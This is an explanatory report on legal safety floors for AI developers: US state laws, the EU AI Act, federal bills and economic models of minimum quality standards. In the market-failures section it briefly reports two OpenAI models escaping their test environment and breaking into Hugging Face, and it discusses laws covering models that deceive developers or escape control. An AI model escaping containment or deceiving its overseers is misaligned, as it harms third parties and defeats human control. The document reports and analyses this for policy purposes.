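# Do mandatory safety floors for AI developers raise overall safety or shift risk elsewhere?

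## What a safety floor is and what it could do

A safety floor is a legal minimum of safety practice or performance that a developer must meet to build or release an AI model. Governments have long set such minimums for medicines, aircraft and childcare, but they are new for advanced AI. California's SB 53, the first broad safety floor for AI in an American state, took effect on 1 January 2026, and the European Union gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models seven months later. Supporters expect floors to stop careless firms from endangering everyone else. Critics say floors may mostly shield the largest firms from competition, push risky work towards people the law does not reach, or produce paperwork without making models safer.

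Every safety floor applies only to some developers, called covered developers. Uncovered developers fall outside the law because of their size, location or type of work. The dividing line is usually a coverage threshold, an amount of annual revenue or of computing power used in training above which the law applies.

### Four forms, from light to heavy

The least demanding safety floor is a duty to disclose. The developer must publish certain facts about a model and must not lie about them, but it may release any model it likes. This duty improves safety only if someone reads the disclosure and acts on it, such as a customer who buys elsewhere or an official who asks questions.

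A duty to follow a risk process requires more of the developer, who must look for specified dangers, decide what to do about them, record the decision and revisit it. The law sets these steps but doesn't dictate what the developer decides, so a developer can complete every step and still release a dangerous model.

A duty to reach a measured result reverses this. The law sets the result, as a crash-test standard does for cars, and the developer chooses how to reach it. An AI version might limit how often a model helps with requests about a nerve agent in a standard test. Economists call a rule that bans products or services below a set quality a minimum quality standard. Such a standard needs a trusted test, and AI has few. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) notes that experts generally agree that safety benchmarks remain contested.

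The strictest form is licensing, under which no one may operate or release a model without permission. Lighter forms let a developer release its model and answer for it afterwards, but under licensing it must satisfy the authority first, so doubts or delays hold up the release. OpenAI publicly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

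### Where the new laws sit

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety floors for developers of "frontier models", the general-purpose systems trained with the most computing power. All three floors fall between disclosure requirements and process requirements. The strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million.

California's law, reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), combines the two lighter forms. Its plain disclosure rule requires every frontier developer to publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model, covering such things as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large frontier developer must also write, publish and comply with a safety framework, which sets out how it will test for severe risks and what it will do about them. The framework must cover ten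 topics, including the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights (the trained parameters), and the risks from models used only in-house. The developer must also summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report and, normally every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use.

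The statute defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Bad medical advice that seriously harms one patient does not meet this definition.

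Unusually, the developer writes its own standard. The state lists the topics it must cover, and the attorney general can sue the developer for breaking its own promises. A developer that promises little therefore gives the attorney general little to sue over. It can also weaken a promise later, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

New York's law follows California's closely, but it sets a shorter deadline for incident reports and adds a registration requirement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on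 file. This resembles a licence, but the items listed in the statute are names, addresses, owners and contact persons, none of which bears on whether a model is safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, is the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor sees unredacted documents, may hold no financial interest in the developer, and may not take a fee that depends on the result. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. But as the NYU Stern Center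 pointed out, the auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own published framework, not whether the safeguards in that framework are good enough. The audit therefore makes the process duty harder to fake, but the law still does not require developers to achieve a measured safety result.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
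|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of floor | Disclosure and self-written process | The same, plus registration | The same, plus registration and audit | Disclosure for most models; risk process for the most advanced |
| Coverage threshold | More than 10²⁶ training operations; strictest duties above $500m revenue | Same | Same | Strictest duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations; Commission can designate smaller models |
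| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Varies with severity under the Code of Practice |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
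| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |

The European floor covers more models and more kinds of harm. All providers of general-purpose models must provide technical documentation and a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission that they are developing one, and assess and mitigate its "systemic risks". According to CSIS, these include large-scale manipulation and rights violations as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Most of these providers use the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that turns the Act's general duties into concrete steps. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

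Europe also has stronger enforcement powers. The Commission can levy fines, demand documents, obtain access to models and order corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters in September 2026 that "in extreme cases" it could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). These powers apply to models already on the market, so the Act still does not amount to a licensing system. For a violation, a developer with $20 billion in revenue risks a fine of $1 million in California and about $600 million in Europe. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

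None of the four laws sets a numerical safety threshold that a model must meet or requires developers to get permission before releasing one. Legislators have tried to go further. California's earlier SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act before the final text. CSIS concluded that the strictest state bills failed while those that mirror existing industry practice became law. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey defends the lighter approach, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The NYU Stern Center wants other states to define what an adequate framework contains. A proposed second version of New York's RAISE Act would require audits by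 state-licensed auditors and might limit developers' computing power, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

### Federal proposals

The United States has no federal floor as of December 2026, though the White House came close to one in the spring. In April, Anthropic gave only restricted access to Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and officials began to consider government review of models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe". According to CSIS, the order President Trump signed in June instead set up a voluntary scheme in which companies may give the government early access to their models.

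The most developed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a bill that would use the same 10²⁶ threshold as the states, require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, and require the very largest to hire independent verifiers. The Department of Commerce would license the verifiers but not the models. The sponsors want uniform national standards to replace a patchwork of state rules, according to their summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). How far a federal law would displace state floors is unsettled. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that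 an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner followed on 24 September with a bill that would create a permanent AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department and set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). A week-long violation could cost more than the maximum penalty for a first offence in any of the three states. Neither bill has become law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor.

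### The two market failures

The case for a safety floor starts from two problems. Buyers cannot see how safe each model is, and some of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people who did not buy it. Without these problems, careless developers would lose sales.

The first condition fails because of asymmetric information, which means that sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers do not. A hospital choosing between two models can easily compare price and speed, but it cannot see how hard each developer searched for dangerous capabilities or what the developer did when it found one. California's legislature gave this as a reason for SB 53, finding that not all developers report in a way that is "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. Voluntary documents do not always help. The NYU Stern Center found frameworks containing sentences such as "we may also solicit external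 expert input", which no auditor could hold a company to. Buyers who cannot tell careful developers from careless ones will not pay extra for care, so careful developers must bear the cost themselves.

The second condition fails because of externalities, harms to people who are neither buyer nor seller, which the market price does not reflect. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had gone beyond their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*). Hugging Face was neither buyer nor seller. Better-informed customers could not have prevented the intrusion, because the models were still being tested and had no customers.

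So the two failures call for different floors. Disclosure can repair the first, provided buyers read and understand what developers publish. It does much less for the second, because even a fully informed buyer has no reason to pay for the safety of strangers. The second failure calls for a rule that makes the developer pay for that safety or change its conduct. The rule could require a process, a result or a licence, or it could make the developer liable for damage afterwards.

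The Hugging Face case also shows how much the reach of these laws depends on their definitions. On a plain reading of SB 53, an intrusion that injures no one and does less than $1 billion in damage is reportable only if the model deceived its developer to get round controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and materially raised catastrophic risk by doing so. European law has a different gap. In *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, Zhang Ying argues that the AI Act's duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, which leaves it open to dispute whether they apply to unreleased models. The American statutes reach further, since a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model and its framework must cover internal use.

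### Four predictions and a way to add them up

Economists and policy analysts predict four effects, and a single floor could produce all of them at once. Careful firms gain, because rivals can no longer undercut them by skimping on safety. Established firms become more entrenched, because the fixed cost of compliance makes it harder for new firms to enter the market. Risk is displaced as the activity that creates it moves from actors the rule covers to actors it doesn't. Compliance becomes symbolic when firms produce the required documents and set up the required offices but don't change their conduct.

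A little arithmetic puts safer conduct and displacement on the same scale. Let h be the average harm from one unit of AI activity among covered developers before the floor. The unit could be a model, a user or a dollar of sales, so long as it stays the same throughout. After the floor, covered developers cause h1 per unit and uncovered developers cause u. Suppose a share d of the covered activity moves to uncovered developers, either because firms relocate or because customers switch supplier. If total activity stays fixed, average harm from the activity that used to be covered is now

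(1 − d) × h1 + d × u.

The floor lowers harm only if this comes to less than h. Provided that u is larger than h1, rearranging gives

d < (h − h1) / (u − h1).

The numerator is the harm the floor prevents for each unit of activity that stays under it. The denominator is the extra harm from each unit that leaves, compared with the harm it would cause under the floor. Activity that the floor never covered causes the same harm before and after, so it doesn't appear in the fraction.

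Suppose the floor cuts average harm among covered developers from h = 10 to h1 = 6, while average harm among uncovered developers is u = 20. The break-even share of activity moving to uncovered developers is then 4/14, or about 29%. If 20% of the activity moves, overall average harm falls from 10 to 8.8. If 40% moves, it rises to 11.6, even though every developer still under the floor has become safer.

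The answer is sensitive to both of the other quantities. If activity that moves is no more harmful than it was before the floor, so that u = 10, the floor helps unless everything moves. If developers comply mostly on paper and h1 falls only to 9, the break-even share drops to 9%. If they comply entirely on paper, h1 stays at 10 and any displacement towards more harmful developers increases overall harm. A legislator can therefore learn little from a figure for displacement without also having measurements of how much safer the covered developers became and how dangerous the uncovered ones are.

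In practice, total activity will change. A costly floor may raise prices and shrink the market, while a floor that buyers trust may enlarge it. With no displacement, activity could grow by two thirds before total harm returned to its old level. With 20% displacement, growth of about 14% would be enough to return harm to that level. A shrinking market reduces harm further, but people also lose the benefits of the missing activity, which the formula leaves out. Entrenched incumbents matter here because less competition can mean higher prices and less use.

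Rare catastrophes are a more serious omission, because they are what the American laws are aimed at. An average of past incidents gives almost no information about an event that has not yet happened. A disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year has about a 90% chance of not happening in a century, so measured values of h, h1 and u could all look reassuring while leaving out the largest part of the risk. Such harm also need not grow in proportion to activity, since one uncovered developer with one sufficiently capable model might be enough to cause it. If the true value of u, including that possibility, were 1,000 instead of 20, the break-even share would fall from 29% to 0.4%.

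## Economic theory of minimum quality standards and licensing

Economists have studied legal minimum standards since the 1970s, mostly for doctors, repair shops and consumer goods. Their models are most relevant to the prediction that careful firms gain when a floor stops rivals from skimping. Their results on this prediction differ, mainly because the models use different assumptions about what buyers can see and what they will pay for.

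### A market that bad sellers have spoiled

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how asymmetric information can ruin a market, using the example of used cars. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they will pay only for average quality. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and owners of the next-best cars drop out too.

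Leland, in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979), asked whether a legal minimum could stop the decline in quality. Each seller in his model has a fixed quality. Better sellers have better alternatives, so they need a higher price to stay in the market. Buyers know the average quality on offer but not the quality of any particular seller.

Suppose sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a seller of quality q has a cost of q, and buyers value the service at 1.5q. If buyers could see each seller's quality, every sale would benefit both sides. But they know only the average, so they offer 1.5 times the average. When everyone sells, the average is 0.5 and buyers offer 0.75. Sellers with quality above 0.75 would lose money at that price, so they leave, which lowers the average to 0.375 and the offer to about 0.56. More sellers then leave, and this repeats until trade stops, because at any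 positive price p the remaining sellers have an average quality of p/2, which buyers value at only 0.75p.

Suppose the law bans sellers whose quality is below a floor L. At price p, the remaining sellers range in quality from L to p, so their average quality is (L + p)/2 and buyers will pay 0.75 × (L + p), which equals p when p = 3L. A floor of 0.2 therefore supports a price of 0.6, and a floor of one third supports a price of 1, just enough to bring in the best seller. Raising the floor above one third attracts no more sellers and only removes some whose work buyers value at more than it costs.

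| Floor | Price | Sellers in the market | Average quality | Total gains from trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | None | – | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.080 |
| 1/3 | 1.00 | 1/3 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| 0.8 | 1.35 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.090 |

The last column is the total value to buyers minus the total cost to sellers across all sales. If buyers could see quality, it would be 0.25, so the best floor recovers 89% of the gains lost to hidden quality. Raising the floor further increases average quality but reduces the gains, so an official who looked only at average quality would set the floor too high.

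The missing 11% would come from sellers below one third, who could do useful, low-priced work if buyers knew their quality. An official who can enforce a floor must be able to measure quality, and could publish the measurements instead. Leland acknowledged that certification would probably do better than licensing, according to a summary of his model on the blog Healthcare Economist. He expected licensing to help most in markets where buyers care a great deal about quality, demand responds little to price, and extra quality costs little to supply, according to the same summary.

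In Leland's general model, some floor is always better than none if buyers cannot see quality at all. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, found that this result depends on Leland's assumption that suppliers' opportunity costs increase. If they decrease, licensing is no longer always desirable.

Leland also warned that a profession or industry that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. In the example, when the floor L is above one third, the average profit of each surviving seller is (1 + L)/4, which rises with the floor. A seller of quality 0.9 earns 0.10 under a floor of one third and 0.45 under a floor of 0.8. A board of the best practitioners would therefore vote for the stricter floor, although it destroys more than half of the total gains.

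California has each developer write its own framework, so a developer cannot exclude a rival by writing a strict one. Leland's warning would apply if legislators required every developer to follow the leading developers' practices.

### Reputation and training

Leland's sellers cannot change how good they are. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, lets firms choose their quality afresh in each period, while buyers judge them by what they sold before. A firm with a good name could then sell shoddy goods at the good price once, pocket the saving and leave the market. To resist, it must earn enough from staying honest. The price of quality q therefore includes a premium:

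p(q) = c(q) + r × (c(q) − c(q0)).

Here c(q) is the cost of making quality q, q0 is the legal minimum, and r is the interest rate over the time buyers take to discover what they bought. Suppose a careful product costs 10 to make, the worst legal product costs 2, and r is 10%. The price is 10.8. A seller who cheats by supplying the worst legal product saves 8 once but loses 0.8 in every later period, and at 10% interest those losses are worth 8 today.

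The premium grows when quality is hard to detect even after purchase, and Shapiro gives safety features as an example. If buyers discover a product's true quality in only one period out of ten, the multiplier rises from 0.1 to 1 and the price from 10.8 to 18. If a stricter floor then raises the cost of the worst legal product from 2 to 6, cheating saves only 4, so the price of the careful product falls to 14. Buyers who want careful products gain, but the cheapest products are no longer available to those who wanted them.

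The careful firm loses half its premium and, with it, half the value of its reputation, which Shapiro describes as a capital loss for firms with good reputations. New firms find it easier to build a reputation. A newcomer has to sell a careful product at the price of a minimum one until buyers learn better, which in the simple version costs it 8 per unit under the old floor and 4 under the new. So a floor can lower an entry barrier, provided that reputation was the barrier and complying is cheap.

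*Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (Shapiro, 1986) treats licensing as a rule about inputs. The state can require a surgeon to train for years, but it cannot ensure that the surgeon takes care in each operation. Training still helps because it makes good work easier, which leaves less reason to cut corners. Shapiro found that licensing tends to help buyers who value quality highly at the expense of those who would have been content with less. It may raise total surplus if buyers cannot observe how much training a seller has, but if they can, a compulsory minimum makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Certification has its own drawback, because sellers may train more than is useful just to impress buyers.

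The American AI laws also mostly regulate inputs, so Shapiro's condition depends on whether customers can observe a developer's safety work. The better a disclosure duty shows customers that work, the weaker his argument for also requiring a minimum amount of it, at least where the customers are the people at risk.

### Two firms competing on price

*Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) models a market without hidden information, in which buyers see quality perfectly but differ in how much they will pay for it. Quality has a fixed cost, such as research, that does not depend on how many units a firm sells. Two firms choose their quality levels and then compete on price. They choose different levels because identical products would start a price war.

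A quality floor forces the lower-quality firm to improve, which makes the two firms' products more alike and intensifies price competition. The higher-quality firm already meets the standard, but it raises its own quality to set its product apart again. It can restore only part of the gap, so prices fall relative to quality. Every buyer is better off, and some people who previously bought nothing enter the market. Ronnen found that a well-chosen floor raises total welfare even if nobody outside the market benefits.

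Much of the cost of a quality floor falls on the better firm. *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition* (Pezzino, 2006) gives numerical versions of the main models. In Ronnen's two-firm model without a floor, the better firm offers about five times the quality of the weaker firm at ten times the price and earns sixteen times the profit. A floor that raises the weaker product's quality by 10% raises the better product's quality by only 0.3% and cuts the better firm's profit by about 3%. The weaker firm's profit rises slightly because the law commits it to a higher quality that buyers then pay for.

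A firm in that position has a reason to commit to a quality level before the regulator sets the standard. In the model in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 1998), when the higher-quality firm does this, the regulator sets a weaker standard and welfare falls. CSIS observes that the state AI laws that passed mirror existing industry practice. This is consistent with the model, although legislators could have copied existing practice because it was the least controversial option.

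### Quantity competition and a third firm

Ronnen's favourable result depends on how firms compete. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, kept the fixed costs of quality but had the two firms choose how much to produce, with the market then setting the price. This makes rivalry milder, because neither firm can win customers by suddenly undercutting the other. Buyers still gain from a mild floor, but the firms lose more than buyers gain, so total welfare falls.

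Carlo Scarpa's *Minimum Quality Standards with More Than Two Firms* (1998) adds a third firm to a model of price competition. By Pezzino's account, a minimum standard in this model lowers the average quality of what people buy. The standard forces the lowest-quality firm to improve, and the middle firm raises its quality to stay distinct from it. This brings the middle firm closer to the best firm, which then earns less from high quality and lowers its own. In Pezzino's own model, where three firms compete on quantity, the middle firm instead lowers its quality, the best firm raises its own slightly, and the average goes up.

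The table converts Pezzino's results into the approximate effect of a floor that raises the weakest product's quality by 10% and drives nobody out.

| Market | Best firm's quality | Average quality bought | Best firm's profit | Buyers' surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, price competition | +0.3% | +1.1% | −3.1% | +3.1% | +0.8% |
| Two firms, quantity competition | +0.1% | +1.5% | −6.3% | +2.3% | −0.5% |
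| Three firms, price competition | −0.02% | −0.07% | −0.5% | +0.3% | −0.01% |
| Three firms, quantity competition | +0.01% | +0.2% | −0.5% | +0.3% | −0.1% |

Buyers gain and the best firm loses in every row. Total welfare rises in some rows and falls in others, but most of the changes are small. Scarpa's perverse effect, a fall in average quality, is less than 0.1%, partly because the third firm's product is so poor that 10% of its quality is very little. The average also falls partly because lower prices bring in people who previously bought nothing, and many of them buy the weakest product. If the product is a smoke alarm, those people are safer than before.

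In both three-firm versions, a harsh floor, at about twice the weakest firm's original quality, drives that firm out. If only the best firm were left in the quantity version, half of the potential buyers would buy, instead of 85%. Average quality would be higher, so a regulator who tracked only quality could conclude that the floor had worked. The best firm's profit would be about two thirds higher than with two rivals, so it has reason to welcome a floor that its rivals can't survive, though it has reason to oppose a mild one. *Minimum Quality Standards and Predatory Behaviour* (Lambertini and Scarpa, 1999) showed that a floor can enable a firm to force a rival out deliberately.

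A floor's effect on national welfare also depends on whose profits a legislature counts. Pezzino finds that when three domestic firms compete on price, a mild floor slightly lowers national welfare. If the best firm is foreign, the same floor raises national welfare, because another country bears that firm's lost profit. By this logic, the European Union has more to gain from a floor than the United States does, because several of the leading developers are American.

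It is hard to say which row describes AI. Developers post prices and change them often, as in Ronnen's model, but they also commit to data centres years in advance, which is closer to Valletti's. Testing an AI model before release is a fixed cost of the kind assumed in all these papers, but monitoring how customers use it costs more as use grows.

### Raising rivals' costs

The idea that large firms gain from regulation comes from a different line of work. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) model a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors that take the price as given. A firm that tries to ruin its rivals with low prices loses money in the meantime. If it raises their costs instead, they cut output at once, the price rises, and the dominant firm profits even if no rival leaves the market. They mention mandatory product standards as one method, since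 a standard can exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

The dominant firm profits if the price it can charge for its existing output goes up by more than its own average cost. With its output held fixed, the price rises by the increase in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) multiplied by

1 / (1 + e / ((1 − s) × f)),

where s is the dominant firm's market share, e is the percentage fall in demand when the price rises by 1%, and f is the percentage rise in the small firms' output for the same price change. Take a dominant firm with 60% of the market, e = 0.5 and f = 2. The multiplier is 0.62. If a floor adds $1 to the small firms' marginal cost, the dominant firm gains so long as complying costs it less than 62 cents a unit. If buyers are more sensitive to price and e = 2, the limit drops to 29 cents.

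When a dominant firm uses regulation to raise its rivals' costs, it does not necessarily harm everyone else. In *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986), Salop and Scheffman explicitly treated regulation as a variable that the dominant firm controls, and found that the effects on price, small firms' output and total welfare could each be positive or negative. Welfare can rise, for example, when production moves from high-cost small firms to a large firm with lower costs.

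Compliance with an AI law also consists largely of fixed costs, such as writing a framework or paying an auditor. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory dealt with variable costs. A fixed cost does not make the next unit more expensive to supply, so a small rival that pays for its audit and stays in business has no new reason to cut output. The dominant firm therefore gains only if some rivals leave or never enter. Fixed costs do make small firms more likely to leave or stay out, because a $5 million compliance bill is 5% of revenue for a firm with $100 million in sales and 0.025% for one with $20 billion.

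Coverage thresholds change who bears this burden. A start-up below the states' $500 million revenue threshold avoids most of the cost. The burden is heaviest for a firm just above the threshold, which must produce the same documents as a developer with forty times its revenue.

### When a careful firm gains

The models have opposite implications for careful firms because they rest on different assumptions about whether buyers already pay more for care. In Leland's market, buyers cannot see care, so they pay nothing extra for it, and the best sellers stay out until a floor makes it profitable to return. In the models of reputation and of price competition, buyers recognise the better firm and pay it a premium based on the gap between its product and the worst one available. A floor narrows that gap and so reduces the premium.

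Sometimes buyers can see a firm's safety work but won't pay for it, because the benefit goes to other people. The firm bears a cost that its rivals avoid. A floor set at the level the firm already meets costs it almost nothing, but its rivals have to spend more to comply. In the first example above, the price rises by $1.23 when rivals must spend another $2 on each unit, and the whole increase is profit for the careful firm. If the floor is higher than the firm's current practice, its own costs rise too, and its advantage shrinks.

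Salop and Scheffman's theory can apply to honest firms as well as cynical ones, because a mandatory standard favors whichever firms can comply most cheaply. A developer may have low compliance costs because it has done the required work for years, or because it has a large legal department and enough revenue to spread the cost, and its support for a bill doesn't show which.

A safety floor can also benefit careful firms when producers share a reputation. *Markets with Untraceable Goods of Unknown Quality* (McQuade, Salant and Winfree, 2009) studies goods such as fruit and vegetables whose producers consumers cannot identify. One grower's bad lettuce lowers the price of everyone's, so each grower skimps on quality, and minimum standards improve welfare. Buyers usually know which company made a chatbot, but a serious accident might still turn the public against AI in general, and careful developers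 would then lose business because of a rival's mistake.

All these gains depend on rivals complying. The models of Leland, Ronnen, Valletti and Scarpa assume that every firm meets the standard in full. In the worked example, if a seller of quality 0.1 can pass a floor of one third by filling in forms, buyers must again allow for any quality from 0 to 1, and the market collapses as before. If compliance costs the careful firm money, that firm is then worse off than with no law.

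### Harm to people who are not customers

Most of these results also depend on buyers wanting the quality that the law requires. That condition fits some AI risks. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models companies that pay for a safer chatbot because its mistakes cost them money, though it leaves out catastrophic risks. The condition fits badly when the harm falls on people other than the buyer, as in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s example of AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. It also fits badly when the buyer wants to do harm, since someone who wants help with a weapon would prefer a model that doesn't refuse.

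Ronnen's mechanism does not operate if buyers attach no value to a safety measure. Neither firm will pay for the measure, so there is no safety gap between their products that a floor could narrow, and no premium that it could erode. The floor then simply adds a cost, and it is worth having if it prevents more harm than it costs. Ronnen noted that benefits to others strengthen the case for standards on safety products, but his result assumes that buyers also want the quality, as they do with good brakes on a car.

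Lambertini and Tampieri (2011), in *Minimum Quality Standard Under Cournot Competition and Pollution*, start from Valletti's two-firm model, in which a mild floor reduces welfare, and add pollution that grows with the square of total output. If the harm from pollution is large enough, a floor that binds the weaker firm raises welfare. In their numerical example, the floor lifts that firm's quality by 10%. Buyers gain 0.00094 and the firms lose 0.00127, a net loss of 0.00033, but the harm from pollution falls by 0.00039, so total welfare rises by 0.00006, or about 0.6%.

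The pollution falls in this model only because the firms produce slightly less. Higher quality does not make each unit cleaner, whereas a good AI floor is supposed to make each use of an AI model less dangerous. Under price competition, output can instead grow, because a floor makes products cheaper relative to their quality and attracts new buyers. Total harm could then rise if each use remains about as harmful as before. Economic models built specifically for AI also account for the chain of firms between developer and user. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a weak standard that applies only to the firms adapting an AI model can reduce safety.

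A floor that protects third parties also gives customers a reason to switch to developers it doesn't cover. In Leland's market, buyers have good reason to stay with regulated sellers, because without the floor they face a pool of products not worth buying. But if a floor adds $2 to the price of a model to protect other people, a customer who switches to an uncovered developer saves $2 without giving anything up.

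## Models built for AI developers

The economic models in the last section assume that each seller makes its whole product. But often one firm trains a general-purpose AI model, and another adapts it for a hospital or a bank and sells the result. A law can set a safety floor for either firm or both, and economic models of this market differ on whether a badly placed floor can make the product less safe.

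### How a weak floor can backfire

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari treat safety as a single number. The developer moves first and brings the model from zero to a level x. The specialist then raises it to y, the level of the finished product. Safer products earn more, so revenue is proportional to y, and the firms divide it in fixed shares. Each firm's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds. If every cost and revenue parameter equals 1 and the firms split revenue evenly, their profits are

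developer: 0.5y − x²

specialist: 0.5y − (y − x)².

Without a floor, each firm adds safety until a little more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue, which happens at 0.25 for both firms. The developer brings the product to 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.5, and each earns 0.1875. The specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer has done, so a developer that did less would end up with a less safe product and lower sales.

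Now suppose the law requires only the specialist to sell at a safety level of 0.49 or above. The existing product, at 0.5, already passes. But the developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 from any starting point. If the developer invests nothing, the specialist must raise safety to 0.49 alone, at a cost of 0.2401 against revenue of 0.245, which leaves a profit of 0.0049, just enough to stay in business. The developer collects 0.245 without spending anything, which is more than its earlier profit of 0.1875. The floor has lowered the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.49 and removed nearly all of the specialist's profit.

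By the same arithmetic, every floor between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. A developer that invests nothing earns half the floor, which exceeds 0.1875 once the floor is above 0.375. Above 0.5, the specialist would lose money doing all the work and would quit, so the developer has to contribute again. Safety falls most, by about a quarter, when the floor is just above 0.375, while floors below that have no effect.

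| Floor on developer | Floor on specialist | Developer reaches | Product reaches | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

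A strong floor on the specialist alone does raise safety. The developer then invests just enough to stop the specialist from quitting and keeps all the profit. If the floor is above 2, no arrangement covers both firms' costs, so the product disappears.

The harm from a weak floor depends on how the firms share revenue. When the developer's share is at most two thirds, floors between 0.5 minus a quarter of that share and 0.5 are harmful. A developer that takes only 10% of revenue has little to gain by free-riding, so the harmful range shrinks to 0.475–0.5 and the worst loss to 5%.

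The firms might also renegotiate their shares once they learn about the floor. In the paper's proof for a floor of 0.49, the firms choose the split that maximises their joint profit. The developer's share rises to about 88% and it invests 0.245, but the product still ends at 0.49. For other floors, the same bargaining rule narrows the harmful range to roughly 0.44–0.5 and halves the worst loss, to about 12%. Laufer and colleagues simulated three standard bargaining rules and found that a floor can backfire under each.

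They also extended the model so that firms invest in performance as well as safety. They proved that some weak floor on the specialist backfires whenever costs are quadratic, the market already rewards both qualities to some extent, and investing in one doesn't make the other too expensive. The requirement that the market already rewards safety limits the result considerably, because a floor backfires by letting the developer withdraw safety it was already supplying. If buyers pay nothing for a kind of safety, such as a model's refusal to help a stranger build a weapon, the unregulated level is zero and no floor can lower it. Backfiring is more plausible for qualities that customers want, such as accurate medical advice.

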